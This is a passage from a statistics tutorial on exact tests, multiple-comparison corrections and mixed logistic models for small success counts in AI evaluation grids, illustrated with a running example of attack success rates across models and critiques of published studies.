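A p-value and an interval from different methods can also lead to different conclusions. For 5/100 against 0/100, the Newcombe interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 11.2 percentage points and excludes zero, although Fisher's p-value is 0.059. Fay and Hunsberger note that the widely used statistics programs R and SAS combine a Fisher-Irwin p-value with an interval that matches the doubled p-value instead. They recommend the doubled p-value with an interval that allows the same error on each side, because researchers usually want to say which rate is higher, not just that the two differ.

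### Reporting the counts

A reader who has the counts can recompute the p-value with any of these methods, so a report should always give them. *LLMs on Drugs* (2025) does this well. It tested whether a language model answers science questions less accurately when told to play someone under the influence of a drug. For each role it gives the number of correct answers out of 100, a Wilson interval and a two-sided Fisher p-value, and it avoids dividing results into significant and non-significant. (It does print some p-values as 0.000, which no Fisher test can produce. "Below 0.001" would be correct.)

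The counts can also help explain a difference in a way that the p-value alone can't. The model got 45 of 100 questions right without a role and 30 of 100 in the cannabis role, with a p-value of 0.041. But the paper also reports that 21 responses in the first condition and 38 in the second contained no readable answer and were scored as wrong. Among the remaining responses, 45 of 79 were right without the role and 30 of 62 with it, which gives a p-value of about 0.4. Dropping unreadable answers isn't a fair comparison either, because the role may have affected which questions the model answered. Still, the role may have reduced the model's ability to answer in the required form more than its ability in science.

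### Less conservative tests

Several alternatives use more of the permitted 5%. The simplest is the *mid-p value*, which adds half the probability of the observed split to the full probability of any more extreme splits. For 5/100 against 0/100, no split is more extreme, so the one-sided mid-p value is half of 0.030, or 0.015.

There are two conventions for making this value two-sided. One doubles the one-sided value and gives 0.030. The other subtracts half the probability of the observed split from the two-sided Fisher p-value of 0.059, which gives 0.045. It counts the mirror-image split (five successes in the baseline and none under attack) in full. Both results are below 0.05 here, but researchers should report which convention they used.

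The mid-p test doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%, but in practice the rate rarely goes far above that. Fay and Hunsberger cite a study that calculated the test's false positive rate at the 5% level for 3,125 combinations of sample sizes and shared success rates. Typically, the rate was at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of the combinations.

*Barnard's test* keeps the guarantee but doesn't fix the total number of successes. It considers all 10,201 pairs of counts that two cells of 100 could produce:

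1. Rank the pairs by how strongly they suggest a difference. A common version divides the difference in rates by its standard error, calculated as if both cells shared one rate.
2. Pick a possible shared rate, and add up the probabilities of all pairs that rank at least as high as the observed one.
3. Repeat this for every shared rate from 0% to 100%, and take the largest sum as the p-value.

*Boschloo's test* follows the same steps but ranks the pairs by their Fisher p-value. Its own p-value is how often an experiment with no real difference would produce a Fisher p-value of 0.059 or less. Since Fisher's test is valid, this can't be more than 0.059, and it is usually lower. Boschloo's test therefore never has less power than Fisher's.

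| Test | Two-sided p-value for 0/100 against 5/100 |
|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.059 |
| Mid-p, mirror image counted in full | 0.045 |
| Boschloo | about 0.044 |
| Mid-p, doubled | 0.030 |
| Barnard, ranked by standardised difference | about 0.026 |
| Chi-squared, without correction | 0.024 |

The last of these is only an approximation, and at these counts it comes without any guarantee.

Lydersen gives a medical example in which the choice of test determines whether a difference is significant at the 5% level. In a trial of adrenaline for children whose hearts had stopped, one of 34 survived for 24 hours on a high dose and seven of 34 on the standard dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, but a Barnard-type test gives 0.028. Three 95% confidence intervals for the difference, including Newcombe's, exclude zero.

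Taking the largest sum in step 3 can be too cautious, because the largest sum may occur at a shared rate that is implausible given the data. For 0/100 against 5/100, Barnard's p-value comes from a shared rate of around 45%, although only 5 of the 200 responses (2.5%) were successes. The *Berger-Boos procedure* considers only shared rates within a very wide confidence interval, such as a 99.99% interval, and adds to the p-value the chance that the interval misses the true rate (0.0001 in this case). In another of Lydersen's examples, this lowers the p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499.

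Researchers are still improving these tests. Baas and colleagues use a computer to search for the set of significant tables that gives the highest average power while keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%, whatever rate the two cells share. Their test is one-sided and has up to 35% more power than Fisher's. It takes less than two hours to construct for up to roughly 300 participants, so it is feasible for two cells of 100. For larger samples, they found that the mid-p test was the best of the methods that don't strictly guarantee the 5% limit.

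Their average gives equal weight to every pair of true rates from 0% to 100%, but most pairs in an attack grid are near zero. They also describe a weighted version, which would suit a grid better if the evaluator fixed the weights in advance. The ranking in Barnard's test needs similar care, because a poor choice can give less power than Fisher's test, as Baas and colleagues note.

### The dispute over fixing the total

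Fisher's test treats both the number of trials in each cell and the total number of successes as fixed, but few experiments fix both. In the running example, the evaluator chose to run 100 trials per cell but didn't choose how many would succeed. Both totals were fixed in the experiment said to have inspired the test, in which a colleague of Fisher's claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She knew that four of the eight cups were of each kind, so she would name four of each, and every total was known beforehand.

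In a 2009 review, Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake concluded that the traditional Fisher's exact test should practically never be used. They argued that tests such as Barnard's and Boschloo's also keep the false positive rate within the significance level and generally have more power in small and moderate samples. The only disadvantage of these tests had been the amount of computation they required, which was no longer a problem with the software available by then. The mid-p test gives nearly the same results with less computation.

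Yates defended fixing the total in 1984. Someone who learns only that 200 responses contained five successes knows something about the overall rate but almost nothing about whether the attack worked. The evidence about the attack is in how the five successes split between the two groups, so it makes sense to compare that split with the other possible splits of five. Little made a similar case in 1989. Barnard had proposed the rival approach in the 1940s, but Fay and Hunsberger report that he and most other discussants of Yates's paper agreed with Yates. They also cite Chernoff, who calculated that the total carries very little information about the difference between the two rates unless they are very far apart.

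Yates also blamed much of the test's apparent weakness on fixed significance levels. The smallest attainable p-value jumps from 0.059 to 0.029, so a cutoff of 0.05 makes the test stricter than intended. A researcher who reports 0.059 as moderate evidence loses much less information than one who calls it "not significant".

The two sides calculate the false positive rate over different sets of experiments. Among experiments with exactly five successes and no real difference, 5.9% put all five in one cell. Among all experiments with a shared rate of 1%, including the many with only one or two successes, a test that counts such splits as significant gives a false positive less than 0.3% of the time. Barnard's approach can count a five-to-nothing split as significant and stay within the permitted 5% because experiments with fewer successes add so few false positives. Yates's supporters question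 why the evidence from this experiment should depend on other experiments that didn't happen. Their critics reply that a significance level is a limit on false positives in the long run, and that Fisher's test stays so far below that limit that it misses real effects.

Keer (2023), in *Hypothesis Testing in Contingency Tables*, describes the debate as still open and attributes the neglect of Barnard's approach mostly to philosophical objections and computing difficulties. For an attack grid, the critics of Fisher's test have the better case. An evaluator who applies the same cutoff to 60 comparisons relies on the test's long-run error rates, and Fisher's test misses many weak attacks while keeping false positives far below the rate the evaluator agreed to accept. Yates's argument is harder to dismiss when someone is weighing the evidence in a single table without a cutoff.

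### When the choice matters

The choice of test matters for results close to the cutoff. In the running example, 14/100 against 0/100 is clearly significant by any of these methods. An attack cell with exactly five successes is significant by every test except Fisher's, so switching tests would add every such cell to the ten significant results. If an evaluator tries several tests and keeps the one with the most findings, the false positive rate is no longer 5%, so the evaluator needs to specify the test before seeing the data.

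Fay and Hunsberger recommend one-sided Fisher tests with matching intervals when speed matters, and tests of Barnard's type when power is the priority. They accept the mid-p test when the false positive rate doesn't have to be strictly guaranteed to stay within the chosen level. For a new grid with rates near zero, Boschloo's test is a sensible default, since it keeps that guarantee and has at least as much power as Fisher's. Fisher's test is conservative, so when a published grid has used it, a significant result at these counts is stronger evidence than the 5% level suggests, provided the trials were independent and the success rates comparable. A non-significant result may mean only that there were too few successes.

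## Allowing for many comparisons

The ten significant results in the running example came from 60 tests. If every attack were useless and each test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, three of the 60 would be significant on average. With independent tests, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%.

This overstates the danger because Fisher's test is very conservative at low counts. The table assumes that the attacks have no effect and that every cell has the same true rate.

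| True rate in every cell | Expected false positives in 60 Fisher tests | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 24% |
| 3% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 5% | 1.3 | 72% |

Chance alone would almost never produce ten significant results at any of these rates, so some of the attacks in the example almost certainly work, but it is harder to tell which of the ten results are real.

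The last column assumes that every comparison has its own baseline. In the example, the five attacks on each model share one, so errors in those comparisons tend to occur together. Suppose a model complies with 3% of requests whatever the attack. Its baseline will have no successes in about 5% of experiments. When that happens, each attack has an 8% chance of reaching the six successes needed to look effective, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 34%. An unusually high baseline can instead make several attacks appear to reduce compliance.

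Sharing a baseline leaves the average number of false positives unchanged but concentrates them in fewer models, so the probability of at least one in the whole grid falls slightly, from 49% to 44% at a true rate of 3%. But if several attacks beat the same zero-count baseline, those results don't confirm each other as independent results would. Running more baseline trials is an efficient safeguard, since each one improves five comparisons.

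### Deciding which comparisons belong together

A *family of comparisons* is the set of tests over which the evaluator wants to control errors. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in that set. The simplest way to keep this rate at or below 5% is the *Bonferroni correction*, which sets the significance threshold for each test at 5% divided by the number of tests.

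The right family of comparisons depends on the claim. If someone is deciding whether to deploy one model, the family is the five comparisons for that model. If a report lists vulnerable configurations, the family is all 60 comparisons. If an evaluator compares every attack cell with every other one, the family has 1,770 comparisons.

| Family | Comparisons | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One model against its baseline | 5 | 0.01 |
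| All attack cells against their baselines | 60 | 0.00083 |
| All pairs of attack cells | 1,770 | 0.000028 |

The largest difference in the grid, 14/100 against 0/100, has a p-value of 0.000075, which easily passes the first two thresholds but fails the third. Treating each model as a separate family is legitimate if readers will use the results one model at a time, but the probability of at least one false positive across twelve such families could be as high as 46%.

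An evaluator who chooses the family of tests after seeing the p-values can often pick one that gives the conclusion they want. Researchers who follow the checklist in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* therefore fix their plan for multiple comparisons and their rule for when to stop collecting data during the design stage.

The family also includes comparisons that the evaluator ran but left out of the report. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes ignoring these as a common error. Suppose the evaluator had tried a sixth attack on all twelve models, found nothing and dropped it. The family would have 72 comparisons and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00069. The cell with 11/100 has a p-value of 0.00073, so it would be significant only if the evaluator left the sixth attack out of the count.

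Attacks that the evaluator tried only in a pilot don't count toward the number of comparisons if the main experiment used new prompts. The pilot then influenced which attacks to test, but its data weren't used to calculate the final p-values.

Dropping prompts can have a larger effect than dropping attacks. With 7/100 successes under attack and 1/100 in the baseline, Fisher's p-value is 0.065. If the evaluator judges the one successful baseline prompt ambiguous and removes it from the baseline only, the comparison becomes 7/100 against 0/99 and the p-value falls to 0.014. Removing ambiguous prompts is reasonable if someone who can't see the outcomes applies a fixed rule to both conditions.

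If the evaluator grades every response with two judges and reports whichever result has the smaller p-value, the false positive rate of a 5% test can reach 10%. The evaluator can avoid this by naming one judge as primary before the run, and can still report the other judge's results as a check.

Some reports give only the most successful attack for each model. If all five attacks and the baseline have a true success rate of 3%, the best of the five will average 5.1 successes in 100 attempts, while the baseline will average 3. An evaluator who compares the best attack with the baseline as if it were the only one tested would mistake some of this gap for an effect. Reporting only the best attack also makes a model look worse if the evaluator tried more attacks on it. All five comparisons belong in the family, even if only the best attack is reported.

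### Why the largest effects shrink on a second run

A configuration may have the highest success rate in the grid because its attack works well, because of chance, or both. Suppose all 60 configurations had a true rate of 5%. The highest count would average 10.6 successes in 100 prompts. If the evaluator reran that configuration on 100 fresh prompts, it would average five.

Selecting significant results also inflates the observed rates. An attack with a true rate of 5% needs at least six successes to differ significantly from a baseline with none, so its observed rate is always too high when the result is significant, averaging 7.2%.

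A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. With a Bonferroni correction for 60 comparisons, an attack needs eleven successes to count as significant. An attack with a true rate of 5% rarely gets that many, but when it does, its observed rate averages 11.6%, more than twice the true rate. Corrections for multiple testing reduce false positives, but they don't adjust the effect estimates of the results that pass.

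The evaluator can account for the selection by widening the confidence intervals so that all 60 are likely to contain their true rates. To do this, the evaluator divides the 5% chance of error among the cells, as with the upper bounds for empty cells. For 14/100, the exact interval's lower limit then falls from 7.9% to 4.9%. This limit is valid even though the evaluator picked the cell because it had the highest count.

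The evaluator can do better by rerunning only the ten significant cells, with new prompts for both the attacks and the baselines. The second family then has ten comparisons, so its Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and an attack needs nine successes against none in the baseline to pass. An attack with a true rate of 10% has a 64% chance of being significant in the first run and passing this threshold in the second, assuming the baselines still have no successes. Applying Bonferroni to the original 60 comparisons instead would give that attack a 42% chance of being significant. The second run needs at most 2,000 responses, compared with 7,200 in the first, and its success rates are free of the selection effect.

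### Four corrections applied to the example

The Bonferroni correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If each of 60 tests uses a threshold of 0.05/60, the chance of any false positive is therefore at most 5%. This holds no matter how the tests depend on each other or which attacks work, provided each p-value is valid.

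*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and never finds less:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, the next with 0.05/58, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

Holm's divisor can fall because a correctly rejected hypothesis can no longer produce a false positive. There is little reason to use Bonferroni instead of Holm, except that Bonferroni is easier to do by hand and to turn into confidence intervals.

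The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The evaluator finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05/60, then declares the i smallest p-values significant.

*Tarone's method* controls the family-wise error rate but leaves out tests that could never reach significance. Here it gives a single threshold of 0.01, as explained below.

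| Successes in 100 | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Tarone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.000075 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.00034 | 0.00083 | 0.00085 | 0.0017 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.00073 | 0.00083 | 0.00086 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.0032 | 0.00083 | 0.00088 | 0.0033 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.0068 | 0.00083 | 0.00089 | 0.0042 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.00083 | 0.00091 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |
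| 7 | 0.014 | 0.00083 | 0.00093 | 0.0058 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.00083 | 0.00094 | 0.0067 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.00083 | 0.00096 | 0.0075 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.00083 | 0.00098 | 0.0083 | 0.01 |
| **Results kept** | | **3** | **3** | **4** | **5** |

The false discovery rate suits screening, where the evaluator plans to follow up a list of promising attacks and can tolerate a few false positives. The rate is an average over many grids, so a 5% rate doesn't mean that each of the four results here has a 5% chance of being false.

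Under Benjamini-Hochberg, whether a result is significant can also depend on how strong the other results in the family are. Suppose the evaluator adds an attack that works on all twelve models with tiny p-values. The family grows to 72 comparisons, and the cell with 8/100 moves from fifth place to seventeenth. The added attack's success therefore raises the cell's threshold from 0.0042 to 0.0118, which makes the cell significant. Adding comparisons can never help a result in this way under Bonferroni or Holm.

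The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. One-sided comparisons with a shared baseline generally have this property, but there is no general proof for two-sided ones. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60, or 4.68, and keeps only two of the ten results. Bonferroni keeps three, even though it also works under any dependence and controls a stricter error rate. For this grid, ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg is probably safe enough for screening, but Holm is the better choice for claims about individual cells.

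### Leaving out tests that cannot succeed

The Bonferroni correction treats each of the 60 tests as able to produce a p-value below 0.00083, but most can't. With two cells of 100, Fisher's test reaches that level only if the cells have at least eleven successes between them. Fisher's test is therefore already conservative here, and Bonferroni makes it more so. If every cell had a true rate of 5%, the probability of any false positive in the grid would be about 1% rather than the intended 5%.

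Tarone proposed a remedy in 1990 that uses the smallest p-value each comparison could attain, which depends only on the total number of successes in the two cells. The evaluator finds the smallest whole number K such that at most K comparisons could produce a p-value of 0.05/K or lower, and uses 0.05/K as the threshold.

| K | Threshold 0.05/K | Total successes needed | Comparisons that can reach it |
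|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 8 | 5 |

The search stops at K = 5. Only five comparisons could pass a threshold of 0.01, so at most five tests can produce a false positive, each with a probability of at most 1%. The 5% therefore doesn't have to be divided among the other 55 as well. In this example, all five pass because every baseline is empty, which gives each comparison the lowest p-value its total allows.

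This also makes Tarone's method less sensitive to abandoned attacks. If the forgotten sixth attack had at most seven successes in each comparison, against a baseline with none, adding its twelve comparisons would leave the threshold at 0.01.

Even Tarone's correction tends to be conservative. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) compares it with other methods for count data in simulations of independent tests. In one set of simulations, which used exact binomial tests in families of five or ten, Tarone's method produced a false positive in at most about 1.2% of experiments.

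The guarantee requires each p-value to remain valid given the totals of all the comparisons. This holds if every comparison has its own baseline, but it can fail when comparisons share one. Suppose a model's five comparisons have totals of 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The zeros mean that the shared baseline had no successes, so all six successes in the first comparison must have come from the attack. Fisher's test gives that split a probability of 2.9% (counting both directions) if the attack does nothing, but the other totals make it certain.

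The five results kept by Tarone's method in the running example therefore don't come with its usual guarantee. An evaluator who wants the guarantee could collect a separate baseline for each comparison, which would take 4,800 more responses. Without collecting more data, the evaluator could instead use the model's total successes across all six of its cells to judge whether a comparison could reach significance. The p-values remain valid because this total doesn't show how the successes in any one comparison split between attack and baseline.

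The repair helps only if many models have almost no successes. Suppose the ten significant cells all came from three models, and the other nine models each had at most eight successes across all six cells. Then only 15 comparisons could reach 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and four results would pass. If the successes were spread more evenly, the repair would leave out few or no comparisons, and the result would be close to Bonferroni's.

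### Estimating the dependence by resampling

Bonferroni and Holm protect against the worst possible dependence, so they can be too strict when tests tend to agree. Resampling methods estimate the actual dependence from the data. The *Westfall-Young method* could work like this for the running example:

1. For each model, pool the 600 responses from its baseline and five attacks, and randomly reassign them to the six conditions.
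2. Recompute all 60 Fisher p-values and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. For each observed p-value, find the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as low. That share is the corrected p-value.

The shuffled grids have the same shared baselines and as few successes as the real one, so the method accounts for both. But shuffling all six conditions together assumes that none of the attacks works. If one attack has many successes, the shuffles spread them over the other cells and the baseline, which distorts the comparison for the remaining attacks. The guarantee for individual attacks requires that the joint distribution of the test results for useless attacks doesn't depend on whether the other attacks work, and shuffling all the conditions together can violate that requirement.

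The *Romano-Wolf method* does not need this condition. It divides each difference by its standard error and uses resampling to estimate how large the largest ratio would be by chance. If the largest observed ratio exceeds that level, the evaluator declares that difference significant, removes it, and repeats the procedure with the rest. The guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples. Cells with no successes are a particular problem, as they were for bootstrap intervals.

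P-values from resampling also have a minimum. With B shuffles, it is 1/(B + 1), because the observed data count as one arrangement. If an evaluator tests each of the 60 cells with 999 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.001, so no result can pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00083, however strong the attack. Each test needs at least 1,199 shuffles, and preferably many more, because a p-value based on only one or two extreme shuffles is very imprecise. The problem is much smaller for Westfall-Young, which compares its p-values directly with 0.05.

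### How the corrections perform on evaluation data

Arawjo simulated eleven ways of handling p-values, including no correction. He compared every pair among 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions tested on the same items, and ran 500 simulated experiments for each setting. The table gives the averages for success-or-failure data. Power here means the share of experiments in which the best condition differed significantly from every other condition.

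| Method | Experiments with a false positive when no differences exist | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The methods that control the family-wise error rate differ by less than two percentage points in power, and the choice among them matters much less than the choice of family. Benjamini-Hochberg finds more differences, but it controls the false discovery rate instead. Its 2.5% doesn't show that it also controls the family-wise error rate, because the two rates are equal when no differences exist and every discovery is false. They diverge when some differences are real.

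*Shaffer's method* improves on Holm's by using the logical links between hypotheses. If models A and B differ, a third model C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality can be true. With three models, the thresholds become 0.0167, 0.05 and 0.05, instead of Holm's 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. When each attack is compared only with a baseline, Shaffer's method gives the same results as Holm's, because any combination of the attacks could be useless.

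Arawjo generally recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, but he found that its worst-case error rate can be too high on lopsided data. If any condition has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, he advises using Shaffer's method for all comparisons. Every baseline in the running example has no successes, so this advice would apply to the whole grid, and the evaluator would end up using Holm.

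His results for confidence intervals also favour simple methods. On success-or-failure data with real differences, a bootstrap method for simultaneous intervals captured all the true differences in only 3% of experiments in its worst setting. The *Šidák correction* captured them all in at least 92% of experiments on the simulated data, even in its worst setting. It is almost the same as Bonferroni but assumes independence. With 60 comparisons, its significance threshold for each is 0.00085, compared with Bonferroni's 0.00083.

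### Corrections in published comparisons

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8).

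The correction covered all 36 pairs of models, not just the eight neighbouring ones. This is sensible, because the scores determine which models are neighbours. All three gaps have a corrected p-value of 0.065. Holm's method never gives a result a lower corrected p-value than a result with a smaller raw p-value, so the value for the first of the three carried over to the others. The five clear gaps also share a corrected p-value, 0.0036, which is 36 × 0.0001. This suggests that their raw p-values were the smallest that about 10,000 shuffles can produce.

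The headline result depends heavily on the correction method. A large-sample approximation from the published scores gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.018, 0.025 and 0.029 for the three gaps, so each would be significant if tested alone. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by three, which gives 0.053, even closer to the cutoff than the published 0.065. The multiplier would still be three if the family contained only the eight neighbouring pairs, because these three p-values are the largest in either family. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would declare all 36 differences significant, because even the largest p-value is below 0.05.

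The test was also unpaired, because the answers to individual questions weren't public. Chandrahas notes that a paired test would probably have more power, so three is an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps. The result shows that small leads need checking, but it is weak evidence that the three pairs of models are tied.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the definition of the family of tests can matter. The researchers told four language models to answer exam questions as different people, such as a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee. For each of 18 subjects, they compared the personas within three groups (sex, ethnicity and type of migrant) on the same 100 questions. This gave ten pairs for every model and subject, or 720 McNemar tests in total. Five were significant, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni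 correction.

The correction counted only the pairs within a persona group, so it multiplied p-values by one, three or six. Sorokovikova and colleagues say they did this because they didn't want to compare personas across groups. But they repeated each set of comparisons for every model and subject, which makes 216 families of tests. If each family had a 5% chance of containing a false positive, about eleven would contain one by chance. Correcting for all 720 tests would require a p-value below 0.00007, which on 100 questions means a gap of at least 15 percentage points.

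The lenient correction doesn't undermine their conclusion that the personas made little difference to exam scores. Five results were significant, far fewer than the 36 expected from 720 tests at a true 5% level. The models gave nearly the same answers whatever the persona, and McNemar's test can't reach significance with fewer than six differing answers. However, the choice of family would matter a great deal to someone who wants to cite one of the two surviving results as evidence of bias.

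In a second experiment, the models judged whether a user's answer was correct. Sorokovikova and colleagues applied no correction because they compared only men with women, but they ran that comparison for several models and for both right and wrong answers, so there were still multiple tests to correct for. The direction of the results is better evidence than their individual significance. In every significant case, the model accepted a woman's answer more often than a man's, whereas we would expect false positives to fall in both directions.

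The third experiment tested salary advice, and 111 of its 400 comparisons were significant. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the overall finding holds without a correction, at least for the prompts tested. Any one of the 111 could still be a false positive.

Corrections can mislead when the researcher hopes for a non-significant result. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (*ProactBench*, 2026) tested 16 models on whether they offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. They correlated three measures of this and six standard benchmarks with one another, and they clearly state that they applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. The measure of help offered after a task is finished had no significant correlation with any of the six benchmarks.

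That is poor evidence that the measure is unrelated to them. Its average correlation with them was 0.51, and a single correlation of that size across 16 models has a p-value of about 0.04 before correction. A stricter correction would make the measure look even more distinctive, because it would be harder for any correlation to reach significance. Harfi and colleagues also give a better argument, which is that the benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, on average, than with the measure (the 95% interval for the difference is 0.08 to 0.57).

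### Whether to correct at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers don't need to adjust for multiple comparisons. In his view, adjustment assumes that chance explains every association in the data, which few scientists studying real phenomena believe. Adjustment also makes researchers miss more real effects, and he thought they should be willing to follow leads that might turn out to be wrong.

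Bonferroni makes real attacks much easier to miss in an attack grid. For an attack with a true success rate of 10%, it cuts the power from 94% to 42%. A false alarm means some extra testing for a developer, but a missed attack may reach users. Critics also find it odd that the evidence about one cell should depend on how many others the evaluator tested. For example, trying a sixth attack doesn't make the model with 11/100 any safer.

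In 2012, Gelman, Hill and Yajima argued instead that differences of exactly zero are rare, so researchers should worry less about false positives and more about getting the direction or size of an effect wrong. They recommend a multilevel model, which counters exaggerated effects by moving extreme estimates towards the average. The next section applies such a model to the grid.

Rothman's first argument is weaker than it looks, because Bonferroni and Holm limit false positives whichever attacks work, so using them doesn't require believing that all the attacks are useless. Greenland and Robins replied to him in 1991 that adjustments which borrow information across the comparisons can improve the estimates, which is similar to the later argument for multilevel models. Effects that are exactly or nearly zero are also more plausible here than in most of social science, since a model that refuses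 every request in the pool may well keep refusing when the attacker adds a useless prefix.

The objection that correction can miss real effects is stronger, but its weight depends on how the evaluator will use the results. A developer choosing which attacks to investigate can reasonably follow up all ten results that were significant before correction, especially if a fresh run comes next. A published claim that a named model is vulnerable to a named attack should account for the result having been selected from many comparisons, and Holm's method does this with little more work than Bonferroni's. In both cases, publishing the counts for every cell lets readers choose a different family of comparisons and redo the correction.

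Another option is to make no formal claim about individual cells in a results table. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, a study of defences against jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) compared six models under five defences with the same models undefended, and did not adjust for the 30 comparisons. They mark cells above the baseline in bold but call this marking descriptive, and they promise a named test and a p-value for every inferential claim.

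This is an honest way to present a grid, provided the text also treats the cells as descriptive. The study counts 11 of the 30 cells as above baseline and concludes that defences sometimes make models less safe. Seven of those cells belong to models with an undefended rate of zero, so a single success puts them above baseline and no result could put them below it. The text also attributes the largest increase, from 24% to 38% of 100 prompts, to the defence itself. A chi-squared test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 for 30 cells.

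A smaller increase in the same grid is stronger evidence. One model's success rate rose from 0% to 11% with a defence that deletes the end of the prompt and checks what remains. If the 100 prompts are independent, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0007, which is below the Bonferroni threshold for all 30 cells.

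## Analysing the whole grid in one model

Each of the 60 tests checks whether one attack works on one model. Readers of a grid usually also want to know whether an attack works better on one model than on another, and separate p-values don't show this. Suppose an attack in the running example has 6/100 successes on one model (p = 0.029 against 0/100) and 5/100 on another (p = 0.059). Comparing 6/100 with 5/100 directly gives p = 1, so it would be wrong to report that the attack works on the first model but not on the second.

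### Comparing effects instead of p-values

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern describe this error in the title of a 2006 article, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In a 2005 blog post with nearly the same title, Gelman gives the example of two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect has a p-value of about 0.012, and the second only equals its standard error. But the difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

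The same problem arises when the p-values are far apart. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2 with one of 0.005. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between the effects is only about 1.1 times its standard error. In the running example, even the strongest cell (14/100) doesn't differ significantly from one with 5/100 (p = 0.051).

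An *interaction test* asks whether the attack's effect differs between the two models. It compares the increase over the baseline on one model with the increase on the other. When both baselines are 0/100, this amounts to comparing the two attack cells. With other baselines, the evaluator needs all four cells:

| | Baseline | Attack | Fisher p-value | Increase | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
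| Model A | 2/100 | 10/100 | 0.033 | 8 points | 5.4 |
| Model B | 10/100 | 20/100 | 0.073 | 10 points | 2.25 |

The attack has a significant effect only on model A, although it adds more successes on model B. The *odds* of success are the successes divided by the failures, and on that scale the effect is larger on model A. Large-sample interaction tests give p-values of about 0.7 for percentage points and 0.3 for odds, so neither test shows that the attack's effect differs between the models. The evaluator still has to choose the scale in advance, because with more data both tests could be significant but disagree about which model has the larger effect. Percentage points are easier to interpret for someone who wants to know how many more harmful responses the attack will cause.

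### A logistic regression for the grid

A *logistic regression* can describe all the cells at once. It works with the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a rate must stay between 0 and 1. For model i, condition j and prompt k:

log-odds of success = α + model_i + attack_j + interaction_ij + prompt_k

- α is the log-odds for a reference model without an attack.
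- model_i is how far model i differs from the reference model when there is no attack.
- attack_j is what attack j adds on the reference model.
- interaction_ij is how much more or less attack j adds on model i than on the reference model. If all the interactions are zero, an attack multiplies the odds by the same factor on every model.
- prompt_k makes a prompt easier or harder to break in every cell that uses it. It is a *random effect*, which means that the regression treats the prompts as draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates how widely they vary. A regression with such a term is a *mixed model*.

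The same change in log-odds can produce different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. Multiplying the odds by five raises a success rate of 1% to 4.8%, and a rate of 10% to 36%. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.62 for GPT-4.1 relative to Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.86. On the reference task, this raises the success rate for a typical species from 26% to 39%. The coefficient for an easier task multiplies the odds by 180, which raises the rate from 26% to about 98%.

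When prompts vary a lot, the success rate for a typical prompt can be far below the average across prompts. If a typical prompt has a 0.7% chance of success and the log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the average success rate is about 3.2%. An evaluator who converts the coefficients directly into a rate, without averaging over prompts, would understate the risk by a factor of nearly five.

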